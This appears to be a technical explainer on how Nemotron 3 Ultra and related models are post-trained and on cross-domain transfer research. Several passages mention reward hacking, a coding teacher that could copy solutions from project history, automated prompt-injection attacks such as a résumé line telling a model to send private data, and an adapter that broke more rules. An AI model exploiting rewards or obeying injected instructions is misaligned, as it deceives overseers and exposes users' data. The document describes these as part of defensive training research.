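If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it only 1%, that token adds 1.96 to the loss. If these probabilities are swapped, the token's own term is close to zero. The student therefore learns mainly to avoid tokens that the teacher is unlikely to produce. Because the student trains on its own text, it is corrected for mistakes it actually makes.

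In DeepSeek's experiment with R1, a helpfulness reward reduced coding skill during reinforcement learning. Training separate experts prevents this because the coding expert never trains on that reward. Categories can still conflict when one student learns from all the experts. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beats GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4, and estimates that it trails the leading models by three to six months. These comparisons measure the finished student's performance, but not how much of each expert's skill it kept.

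## Nemotron 3 Ultra: a larger reward model and a teacher for each task category

Nvidia, like DeepSeek, now trains separate specialists and merges them into one model. It used this method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026 with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. In the 2024 pipeline for Nemotron-4 340B, one reward model filtered the dialogues and ranked most of the preference pairs. Ultra's reward model is larger and writes out its reasoning, but Nvidia uses it mainly for conversation.

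*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Nvidia, 2026) describes three main steps after pre-training: SFT, then reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks at once, and finally learning from more than ten specialized teachers, which Nvidia trained in parallel.

### Which answers Nvidia kept

Most of the training answers came from other companies' open models. For the conversation data, Nvidia took prompts from public chat collections and used GLM-5, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, to generate several answers to each. A generative reward model chose the best answer. GLM-5 then played the user and continued the conversation, for example by challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

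Nvidia deliberately left a weaker answer in an earlier turn of some dialogues. SFT trained the model only on the last answer, so it practised responding well after a poor turn without learning to write poor answers.

Other categories have different filters. Some of the data in the table trained Ultra itself, and some trained only the teacher for general reasoning.

| Data | Trained | Answers written by | Filter |
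|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Ultra | GLM-5 | Reward model picks the best of several |
| Contest programming | Ultra | gpt-oss-120b | Rejection sampling |
| Code for graphics chips | Ultra | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | Must compile and compute correctly; fastest version kept |
| Software repair | Ultra | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder | Rules about how the model worked |
| Mathematics | Reasoning teacher | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A judge model compares the solution with a reference answer |
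| Science | Reasoning teacher | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A judge model grades correctness |
| Contest programming | Reasoning teacher | DeepSeek-V4 | Must compile |
| Mathematical proofs | Reasoning teacher | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Format and length |

The judge for mathematics and science was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A small judge is less of a problem in mathematics, where it only has to check a solution against a reference answer. It approved 545,431 solutions to 95,164 problems.

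Compilation is a much weaker check, because a program can compile and still give wrong results. Nvidia sampled ten solutions to each of about 18,000 contest problems and dropped only those that failed to compile. It does not explain why it ran no tests, but one possible reason is its earlier OpenCodeReasoning experiment, in which a smaller model learned more from failed solutions than from correct ones.

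Nvidia says little about the rejection sampling for Ultra's own contest code. For a closely related dataset, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept only correct programs when a problem came with tests. Otherwise, it generally chose longer reasoning, which was assumed to be more thorough.

For software repair, Nvidia dropped attempts in which the model never ran the tests, alternated between editing and testing without progress, or left debugging commands in the finished code. A model trained to imitate such attempts learns these careless habits, even when the attempts succeed.

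For proofs, Nvidia checked only that each answer had the required structure and was not cut off for length. The 82,737 examples included attempts to write proofs and attempts to verify them, but there was no answer key to check which were right.

### How the reward model reaches a verdict

The generative reward model takes as input a conversation and two possible answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores each answer and adds a third number that ranks the two. Its output combines the two kinds of judgement described at the start, ratings and comparisons. The ranking is useful when both answers deserve the same rating but one is slightly better. Nvidia trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the scores and the ranking well.

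The reward model for Nemotron-4 340B gave its five ratings without writing out any reasoning first. A generative model can work through a calculation or go back over the user's request before giving its judgement, which should help with errors that are hard to spot. It also takes more compute, because it writes this text for every pair of answers. Ultra's joint reinforcement learning uses 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 judgements.

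Nvidia can also give the reward model written principles. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a flat. Answer A gives a recommendation in three sentences, while answer B sets out the costs over two pages. The model should rate A higher under the principle "be brief" and B higher under "show the calculation". If it gets both principles, it writes a score for each answer and a ranking under each principle, then an overall judgement. Only the overall scores serve as rewards for the policy. If it gets no principles, it evaluates general helpfulness and quality.

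This flexibility mattered in training the chat teacher, which took several rounds of reinforcement learning. After each round, Nvidia tested the teacher on internal conversation benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and collected data to correct them. Nvidia could then change the principles without retraining the reward model. A conventional reward model would usually need new labels and another training run if the criteria for a good answer changed.

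Unlike Kimi K2's critic, which also applies written criteria, Nvidia's reward model is separate from the policy.

### Why Nvidia made the reward model as large as the policy

Nvidia reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Written reasoning reduced the problem but left many failures. Nvidia therefore trained a new reward model on more data, starting from Ultra's SFT checkpoint.

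The argument is plausible, and Meta gave a similar reason for starting Llama 2's reward models from the chat model. A reward model built from the policy's own weights should at least be able to interpret most of the policy's outputs.

However, Nvidia publishes no figures to support the claim. It does not show how often policies of different sizes exploited the same reward model, or compare chat teachers trained with the old and new reward models. It also changed both the size of the reward model and the amount of training data, so even a clear improvement would not show that size was the cause.

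DeepSeek's experience suggests that the questions a reward model is trained on may matter as much as its size. R1's coding got worse when R1 was trained with a helpfulness reward model of its own size, which had learned only from questions that needed no long reasoning. A reward model built from Ultra also shares any factual errors Ultra had learned by the end of SFT.

Reward models as large as the policy are not new either, since Nvidia had already built one for Nemotron-4 340B.

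Nvidia built the new reward model after SFT, so an earlier one must have chosen GLM-5's answers for SFT. A weaker reward model is less risky for filtering than for reinforcement learning, because filtering gives the policy less opportunity to exploit it.

### From one joint run to many teachers

Ultra's reinforcement learning on all tasks includes mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, instruction following, web search, office work and several other areas. Each training step uses 512 prompts with 16 answers each, for a total of 8,192 answers. If Nvidia divided the prompts evenly among the 15 or so kinds of task it lists, each kind would get about 34 per step.

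Nvidia says it trained specialized teachers because, as it added more kinds of task, each contributed less to a training step and balancing them became harder. When training a specialist, Nvidia can use every step for one subject and choose data and settings that suit it.

The teachers are also trained with different rewards. The software engineering teacher changes code in a real project, and hidden tests determine whether the change works. The project's later history may contain the official solution, which the teacher could copy to pass the tests, so Nvidia deleted that history and blocked commands that could download it again.

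Nvidia trained another teacher not to follow instructions hidden in documents, such as a line in a résumé telling the model to send private data elsewhere. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, rewrote each attack until the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and Nvidia kept only the attacks that succeeded. A program then checked whether the teacher carried out the forbidden action.

The teacher for instruction following and factuality is rewarded for declining to answer when it is unsure. Nvidia adjusted this reward during training, because a model rewarded too heavily for declining will stop answering questions it could get right. Nvidia also mixed in rewards from the generative reward model to keep the teacher's answers helpful while it trained on strict instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues had used a general reward model for the same purpose, and lost most of their gain on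 IFBench.

### The reasoning teacher and the humanities

Nvidia started the general reasoning teacher from the student, Ultra after the joint run, and gave it more SFT. The answers in this SFT data contained 40 billion tokens, of which 59% concerned science (including some subjects outside the natural sciences), 24% mathematics, 10% contest programming and 7.5% general tasks. After this training, the teacher was already strong in mathematics, code and natural science, so Nvidia then focused reinforcement learning on subjects such as the humanities and sociology. It reports that this led to significant improvements in all domains.

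If so, this is a striking case of transfer in a very large model, a subject Nvidia also studied with Nemotron 3.5 Super. But Nvidia reports scores only for the student and the finished teacher.

| Benchmark | Student | Finished teacher | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| GPQA | 85.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.7 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
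| IMO-AnswerBench | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.0 |
| Apex Shortlist | 68.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and Apex Shortlist consists of hard mathematics problems. The entire difference between the first two columns could come from the 40 billion tokens of SFT, most of which are in the subjects tested. To show transfer, Nvidia would have to publish the scores after SFT but before reinforcement learning. It also does not report the number of training steps or the gain in the humanities themselves, so readers cannot compare the effect on the trained subjects with the effect on the others.

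The table shows that the teacher roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written most of the teacher's new training data. The teacher scored 4.5 points higher on IMO-AnswerBench. Nvidia had kept only the mathematics solutions that the judge marked correct, so the teacher learned from solutions that were better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average output.

Nvidia then trained another teacher from this one, for competitive programming. Nvidia removed every problem that the reasoning teacher solved in all eight attempts, leaving only about 3,500. Reinforcement learning on these raised the LiveCodeBench score by another 2.4 points.

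### How the student learns from its teachers

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that category calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Nvidia's objective, which training maximises, is

objective = Σᵢ λᵢ · average of Σₜ [ log πᵢ(yₜ) − log π(yₜ) ]

Here i stands for a category and its teacher, and λᵢ is the category's weight. The average is over prompts from the category and the student's answers to them. The t-th token of an answer is yₜ. Given the prompt and all the tokens before yₜ, the teacher assigns it probability πᵢ(yₜ) and the student assigns it π(yₜ).

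The bracket is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher gives it a lower one. Suppose the student gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. If the student samples the first token, the bracket is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, so training makes that token more probable. If it samples the second, the bracket is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so training makes that token less probable. The average is −0.22, which is the negative of the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. This average reaches its maximum of zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

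Distillation gives the student much more detailed feedback than a reward for the whole answer, because each token gets its own advantage. In GRPO, every token in a 10,000-token answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in good steps of a failed solution. Distillation also doesn't need a group of answers to compare, and Nvidia found no benefit in drawing more than one answer per prompt.

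DeepSeek's formula for V4 compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas Nvidia uses only the token the student wrote. Nvidia also tried matching the teacher's full distribution, or its most likely tokens, and got worse results on some tool-use tasks. It suspects that the teacher's full distribution is unreliable in the middle of a text the teacher would never have written. Nvidia calls these experiments preliminary, so they do not show that DeepSeek's choice was wrong.

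For categories without a specialist, Nvidia used a copy of the student from before distillation as the teacher. At the start, the student and the copy predict identical token probabilities, so the objective doesn't change the student. If training on other categories moves the student away from its earlier behaviour, distillation from the copy pulls it back.

### A warmup before distillation

Merging the teachers did not work well at first. Many had gone through SFT on data the student had never seen, and they reasoned differently from the student. The student's answers were therefore unfamiliar to these teachers, and the probabilities they assigned were a poor guide. Nvidia addressed this with a warmup, a short round of SFT that trained the student on some of the teachers' data.

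| Benchmark | Student | Distillation without warmup | With warmup | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

This is one of the few comparisons in which a developer trained a model of this size with and without a particular stage of training. In office work, the student closed 31% of the gap to its teacher without the warmup and 86% with it. In web research, the figures were 10% and 67%.

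The warmup may not have worked entirely as Nvidia suggests. SFT on a teacher's data can itself raise the student's score, and Nvidia does not report scores from after the warmup but before distillation. The results with warmup are also identical to those of the finished model, which went through two rounds of distillation, and Nvidia does not say whether the runs without warmup also had two.

### Gains by category

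After the first round of distillation, Nvidia trained additional teachers from the improved student and used them, along with earlier ones, in a second round.

| Benchmark | SFT | Joint RL | Distillation, round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
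| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest code) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |
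| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |

The recovery rate is the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closed:

recovery = (final score − score after joint RL) / (teacher's score − score after joint RL)

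On IMO-AnswerBench, the student scored 84.5 and the teacher 92.5, a gap of 8.0 points. The final model scored 88.6, recovering 4.1 points, or 51% of the gap.

The recovery rate is sensitive to small errors. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems, so the teacher's score is uncertain by about ±2.6 points. The same gain would be a recovery of 75% if the teacher scored 90.0 and 39% if it scored 95.0. The gain is also slightly below the roughly 4.7 points needed to clearly exceed chance when only total scores are known.

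Joint reinforcement learning and distillation helped most in different categories. The joint run produced most of the gain in customer service (27.0 points, against 10.2 from distillation) and instruction following (16.1 against 3.3). On IFBench, which has only 300 prompts, the gain from distillation could be due to chance. Distillation did more for office work (17.8 points, against 5.7 from the joint run) and software repair (5.9 against 2.3). In mathematics, the joint run made no clear difference.

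The OmniScience score changed the most, from 4.8 to 78.7. It rises when a model declines to answer instead of giving a false answer, which the factuality teacher was trained to do. Ultra's high score therefore comes more from declining to answer than from knowledge, since it answered only 24.1% of the benchmark's questions correctly, the second-lowest share among the seven models Nvidia compared.

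### Strong recovery with tools, weak recovery in reasoning

On Terminal Bench, where a model completes tasks by typing commands, the student scored four points higher than its teacher. Nvidia found that the student did much better than the teacher on data-science tasks and suggests that training in office work helped, but does not give scores by type of task. The software engineering teacher, which also works with typed commands, could have helped too. The recovery of 173% looks large partly because the Terminal Bench teacher was only 5.5 points ahead of the student to begin with.

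On Humanity's Last Exam, the student recovered only 17%. The reasoning teacher's lead came from additional SFT and reinforcement learning, including training on billions of tokens generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had not seen. According to Nvidia, the student rarely produced the kind of reasoning that the teacher had learned from this data, so the teacher had little chance to reinforce it.

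If a problem requires an unusual substitution that the student tries only once in 5,000 answers, the teacher can show which tokens in the failed attempts are unlikely, but it never writes the substitution for the student to imitate. Filtering a model's own answers has the same limit, because it can only select from answers the model produces. Choosing a tool or admitting uncertainty is easier to teach this way, because the student already does both some of the time and only has to learn when.

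The warmup results support Nvidia's account. Light SFT made the student's tool use resemble the teacher's but hardly helped on Humanity's Last Exam. The reasoning teacher's other benchmarks fall in between. Nvidia's scores imply that the warmup recovered 36% of the gap on Apex Shortlist, 55% on MMLU-Pro and 57% on GPQA, although the last two gaps were only 2.0 and 3.5 points. Humanity's Last Exam may be the hardest case because many of its questions require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning.

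Nvidia suggests giving the student and teachers the same SFT stage, or training the teachers first and using their answers for the student's SFT. It had no time to test either. The second approach would show the student the missing reasoning directly, but would train it on text it had not written.

### Tests saved for the end

Like Ai2, Nvidia held back some benchmarks, running PinchBench and ProfBench only once, on the finished model. PinchBench tests coding agents, and ProfBench tests research tasks from finance, consulting, chemistry and physics. Ultra scored 90.0 on PinchBench and 56.0 on ProfBench, where the best open-model scores in the comparison were 91.3 and 59.9. These results make it less likely that Ultra does well only on the benchmarks Nvidia tracked during development. But without scores from earlier stages, they don't show how much any stage contributed.

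The evidence is weakest for conversation, although the new reward model was used mostly there. The results include IFBench and Multi-Challenge, which test whether a model follows instructions and keeps track of a long exchange. Nvidia publishes no comparison, such as Chatbot Arena or Arena-Hard, in which people or a judge model choose between Ultra's answers and another model's.

### All tasks at once or one after another

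Nvidia explained the joint run in an earlier white paper on the whole family, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). It had trained previous models on one kind of task after another, which often made some skills worse. It found training on all the tasks together "more stable, less prone to reward hacking and overall better". One possible reason is that, in a joint run, a change that raises the chat reward but damages the model's code immediately lowers the code reward.

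The white paper's evidence comes from Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its scores on many benchmarks rose steadily during a single joint training run. This shows that joint training can improve many skills together, but the white paper reports no results from a staged run on the same tasks.

Yang and colleagues, also at Nvidia, took the opposite approach and trained Nano's base model mostly one domain at a time. They argue that this rarely damages earlier skills and lets developers choose the best settings for each domain. It also saves computing time, because answers within one domain have similar lengths and checking times. In a joint run, short chat answers may have to wait for long programming tasks to finish.

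The order of training matters in this approach. Yang and colleagues trained for instruction following first, because training on strict requirements could lower Arena-Hard scores, while later training on human preferences hardly affected instruction following. Their previous model used a different order. They say no single order is best for all models, because the best order depends on how a model behaves after SFT.

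They combined multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage, because these domains did not interfere with each other and took similar amounts of time. Despite the ordering of the stages, some shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at mathematics, and training on preferences could still weaken its instruction following somewhat. To repair these losses, they added on-policy distillation from three earlier versions of the model, each strong in a different area. The mathematics teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning.

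The finished models offer the nearest thing to a direct comparison.

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano (joint) | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (mostly staged) |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 70.4 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| GPQA | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| IFBench | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Arena-Hard, version 2 | 67.7 | 83.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.2 |
| BFCL, version 4 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| WMT24++ (translation) | 86.2 | 84.1 |

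The staged model is well ahead in most categories. Yang and colleagues credit their training pipeline for the lead, but they also used different SFT data, including millions of mathematics solutions generated by newer DeepSeek models, and added distillation. Any of these could explain much of the lead.

In NVIDIA's own tests, 52 steps of distillation raised the model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5. Starting from the same version of the model, 160 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward model raised it to 80.7. The two methods scored about the same in creative writing, at 71.0 and 71.2. The step counts understate the training that distillation required, because they leave out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

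Ultra combines both approaches by training the student in a joint run and the teachers separately. A developer who trains in stages has to find a good order, and for a model of Ultra's size, each attempt means repeating expensive runs. Separate teachers can train at the same time, and Nvidia can retrain one that turns out badly without redoing the others.

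## Does training in one category improve the others?

Nvidia gave Nemotron 3 Ultra a separate teacher for each category of task, partly because training on everything at once had become hard to balance. Separate teachers matter less if training in one category also improves the others, and more if it damages them. Most training stages of very large models mixed several categories, so it is hard to tell from their results how one category affects the others. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

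### What a test of transfer needs

Transfer is the effect of training in one category on performance in another. Testing for it requires training a model on data from a single category and scoring it in every category before and after. If the data covers two categories, a gain in a third could come from either. The scores before and after must also come from the same starting model, because differences between models may come from pre-training.

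A simple ratio expresses the result:

transfer ratio = gain in another category / gain in the trained category

A ratio of 1 means that the other category gained as many points as the trained one, and a negative ratio means that the other category lost points. Among the very large models, DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a proper test, because its first round of reinforcement learning used only reasoning problems. AIME rose by 15.0 points, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8, so the ratio for conversation is 0.38 on AlpacaEval and −0.25 on Arena-Hard.

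The ratio needs careful interpretation because points on different benchmarks are not equivalent, and a very small gain in the trained category makes the ratio very large.

### Mathematics alone, with and without a teacher

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base only on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, using GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Two other copies were trained by SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one on solutions with long reasoning and the other on more direct solutions. Rejection sampling had already removed solutions with wrong final answers.

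They then tested all three copies on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks for other kinds of reasoning, and four that need little reasoning, such as IFEval. The averages below come from the individual scores, because some averages printed in the paper do not match them. (For the reinforcement learning model's other reasoning, the paper prints 60.0 where the four scores average 51.0.)

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Ratio, other reasoning | Ratio, non-reasoning |
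|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | | |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 0.69 | −1.11 |
| SFT, direct answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 3.05 | −3.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores in all three groups. SFT on long reasoning did almost as well in mathematics, but that model lost more points on the non-reasoning tests than it gained in mathematics. Its IFEval score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The ratio of 3.05 for SFT on direct answers mostly reflects how little that model improved in mathematics.

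Much of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from one benchmark, ACPBench, which tests planning. The starting model scored 10.7% on it, and all three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. A base model that has never learned to answer questions may fail such a test because it does not give its answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the ratio for other reasoning falls from 0.80 to 0.36 for reinforcement learning, and from 0.69 to 0.04 for SFT on long reasoning.

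Huan and colleagues' index averages percentage changes in scores instead of changes in percentage points. This gives ACPBench even more weight, because its rise from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%, while LiveCodeBench's rise from 29.7% to 40.6% counts as 37%.

The losses may also be partly due to the format of the model's answers. After SFT on long reasoning, the score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises invented facts, dropped from 35.7% to 2.3%. A drop this large suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read.

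The experiment changed both the training method and the source of the training text. The SFT copies imitated another model's text, while the reinforcement learning copy trained on its own answers. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better, but these models differed in the source of their training text and in many other ways. An experiment with SFT on a model's own answers, described below, helps to separate the two effects.

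### Which kinds of reasoning need their own data

Programs can check answers in subjects other than mathematics. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. For each domain, they used reinforcement learning to train fresh copies of Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on 3,000 problems. They trained another copy of each model on all 18,000 problems together.

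Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included problems from the same domain. The pattern was similar at both model sizes, although table scores gained slightly more from training on other domains at 32 billion parameters.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models were pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice helped them use what they had learned. They did not test this directly, and benchmark difficulty is a competing explanation. Within mathematics and code, the easier benchmarks gained clearly from training in other categories, while AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench gained much less. The tests with the lowest starting scores gained the least.

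Gains can also be narrow in longer training runs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the full Guru collection scored 45.2 out of 100 on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues and gets partial credit for a partly correct solution. Two models that other groups had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics, scored 0.5 and 1.2. One of these scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.9% for the Guru model. Its skill in competition mathematics evidently helped little with logic puzzles, though the Guru model had the advantage of training on puzzles of the same kind.

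Training on the mixture matched or beat training on the target domain alone, with little sign that the domains interfered with one another. The mixture contained all 3,000 problems used in the target-domain training, plus 15,000 others.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues compared training on a broad set of mathematics problems with training on a subset without the easier ones. The harder subset gave better results on all three mathematics benchmarks, including 58.4% against 52.1% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but a worse result on the coding benchmark HumanEval, 73.1% against 82.3%. A gap of 9.2 points on 164 tasks is not quite conclusive when only the totals are known, but accuracy on HumanEval also collapsed partway through the run on harder problems. A filter that improves results in the trained category can therefore worsen them in another,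 and a developer who tests only mathematics will miss the losses.

### Five datasets, one at a time

The largest model in this group of studies is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train it separately on each of five datasets: software engineering, complex instructions, office work with tools, charts, and long documents. Each run used LoRA and produced its own adapter, a set of added parameters.

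Both authors work for Surge AI, which supplied all five datasets and built four of the 12 main benchmarks, so the company has an interest in good results. But the paper lists every other evaluation of the five adapters, including those that showed no gain, and gives a 95% interval for every change.

Each adapter improved performance in its own category by 4.5 to 13.8 points on the main benchmarks. The only result relevant to transfer comes from Mehta and Chen's test of the document adapter on AutomationBench, where a model carries out office tasks through mail, chat and spreadsheet services. The adapter had been trained on questions about PDF files, with none of these services.

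| Adapter | Pass rate on AutomationBench | Tasks with at least one broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 13.5% → 21.5% | 34.7% → 40.0% |
| Office work with tools | 14.8% → 27.5% | 37.3% → 32.5% |

The document adapter gained 8.0 points on office work, nearly two thirds of the gain from training on office work directly. It gained 13.8 points on GDP.pdf, the document benchmark, so its transfer ratio (the first gain divided by the second) is 0.58. Under GDP.pdf's corrected marking criteria, it gained 18.6 points on that benchmark, which lowers the ratio to 0.43.

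The model also broke more rules. The office training gave little or no reward when the model changed something it should have left alone, whereas questions about documents give it no chance to do such harm. The adapter apparently carried over the persistence needed to finish a task, but not the restraint.

Other gains did not transfer even to similar benchmarks or to different setups of the same benchmark. The coding adapter added 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but made no clear difference on SWE-bench Verified, a similar benchmark, in the same software setup. On Terminal-Bench it gained 6.3 points in the setup used for training and 1.6 in another, where the interval included zero. The chart adapter had learned to measure charts with tools, so it gained 11.2 points on one chart benchmark when it could run code and crop images, but 0.2 when it could not.

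Five adapters, each trained on one of five categories, can be tested on a category they were not trained on in 20 combinations. Mehta and Chen report results for one of these, which is a clear example of transfer but does not show how common transfer is.

### From the humanities to knowledge tests

The studies discussed so far all trained models on tasks with fairly definite answers. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) began with synthetic preference data for the humanities and social sciences, where quality is largely a matter of judgement.

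They took web documents from 14 fields and had a 30-billion-parameter model write an instruction that could have led to each one. The same model then wrote its own document from the instruction and scored both documents against a rubric. It rewrote the better document to be slightly worse, with less depth, emotion or originality, but just as readable. The better document became the chosen answer and the worse copy became the rejected one. Because the two are close in quality, a model trained on the pair learns a finer distinction than it would if the rejected answer were plainly bad.

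Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on about 210,000 such pairs, and on other datasets for comparison. They tested the resulting models on 17 benchmarks, which they divided into human-preference tasks (such as writing and role-play) and knowledge tasks (a broad group that includes instruction following and reading).

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Human-preference average | Knowledge average | Long texts | World knowledge |
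|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.04 | 59.61 | 47.65 | 74.90 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.15 | 60.73 | 51.49 | 75.15 |
| Web document always preferred | 60.53 | 60.29 | 51.57 | 75.06 |
| BridgeAlign | 65.35 | 61.17 | 51.55 | 74.93 |

BridgeAlign raised the human-preference average by 3.31 points and the knowledge average by 1.56, or 47% as much. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model can improve in both without a trade-off.

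The knowledge gain probably has little to do with the humanities, though. UltraFeedback, a general dataset, produced over two thirds of the gain while hardly changing the human-preference average. A cruder rule that always preferred the web document to the model's version (third row) made the model worse at human-preference tasks but still raised its knowledge average. The score on long texts rose by 3.4 to 4.1 points with every preference dataset in the comparison. Something common to preference training, perhaps a change in the length or form of the answers, seems the more likely cause.

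World knowledge did not change. None of the 17 benchmarks is devoted to mathematics or code, though MMLU has some mathematics questions, so the study gives little evidence on whether better judgement in the humanities helps with either. Nvidia's claim that training on the humanities and similar subjects improved Ultra's reasoning teacher in every domain has no independent support here.

### Shared habits and changes of format

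One explanation for transfer is that different tasks reward the same habits. Moonshot relies on a similar idea when it trains Kimi K2's judge on checked answers and expects it to judge essays better as well. Mehta and Chen describe a task that required the model to convert invoices to dollars at the latest available rates. The original model searched for the file with the rates, couldn't find a way to list the files, and used rates it remembered. With the document adapter, the model kept searching until it found the spreadsheet and used those rates. The adapter's training on questions about long documents had rewarded looking up values rather than guessing them.

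The pattern holds across the benchmark. On tasks that came with a spreadsheet, the share in which the model never opened the spreadsheet or file service fell from 27.5% to 11.7%. Mehta and Chen had other language models compare pairs of attempts and describe what had changed, but they chose tasks that only the trained model had solved, which would favour finding improvements. The two percentages are more reliable than these descriptions because a program counted the model's actions over all attempts.

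Even so, the figures do not prove that the new habit caused the higher pass rate. On the main benchmarks with records, the trained versions wrote 1.23 to 2.07 times as many tokens per attempt as the original model, so some of the benefit may come from longer attempts.

A change in format can look like a habit shared across categories. A trained model may score higher because it puts the answer where the scoring program looks for it, or lower because it adds something the program rejects. On one chart benchmark, Mehta and Chen measured a gain of 7.35 points under the official scoring, which required the answer to appear inside a given marker, and 6.45 points when the answer could appear anywhere in the response. About an eighth of the official gain therefore came from format.

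Their instruction-following adapter shows the opposite effect. One IFBench constraint requires each line to start further to the right than the one before. After training, the model more often put these lines in a code block, whose opening and closing marks are not indented, and its success rate on this constraint fell from 56.9% to 33.3%. It could presumably still indent lines as well as before.

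To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained each copy until its accuracy levelled off, so that it had time to learn the answer format, and repeated the experiment on the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start. They also point to earlier findings that Qwen models can improve in mathematics even when the rewards are random. An improvement in mathematics after training on another subject may therefore mean that the model has begun to use a skill it already had more reliably.

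The researchers looked for new skills by giving the models many attempts at each problem. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so it could already solve as many of the problems occasionally. The original 32-billion-parameter model never caught up with its trained version. On zebra puzzles, the trained models of both sizes solved problems that the originals did not, so training seems to have added some new skill there.

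### Drift from the starting model

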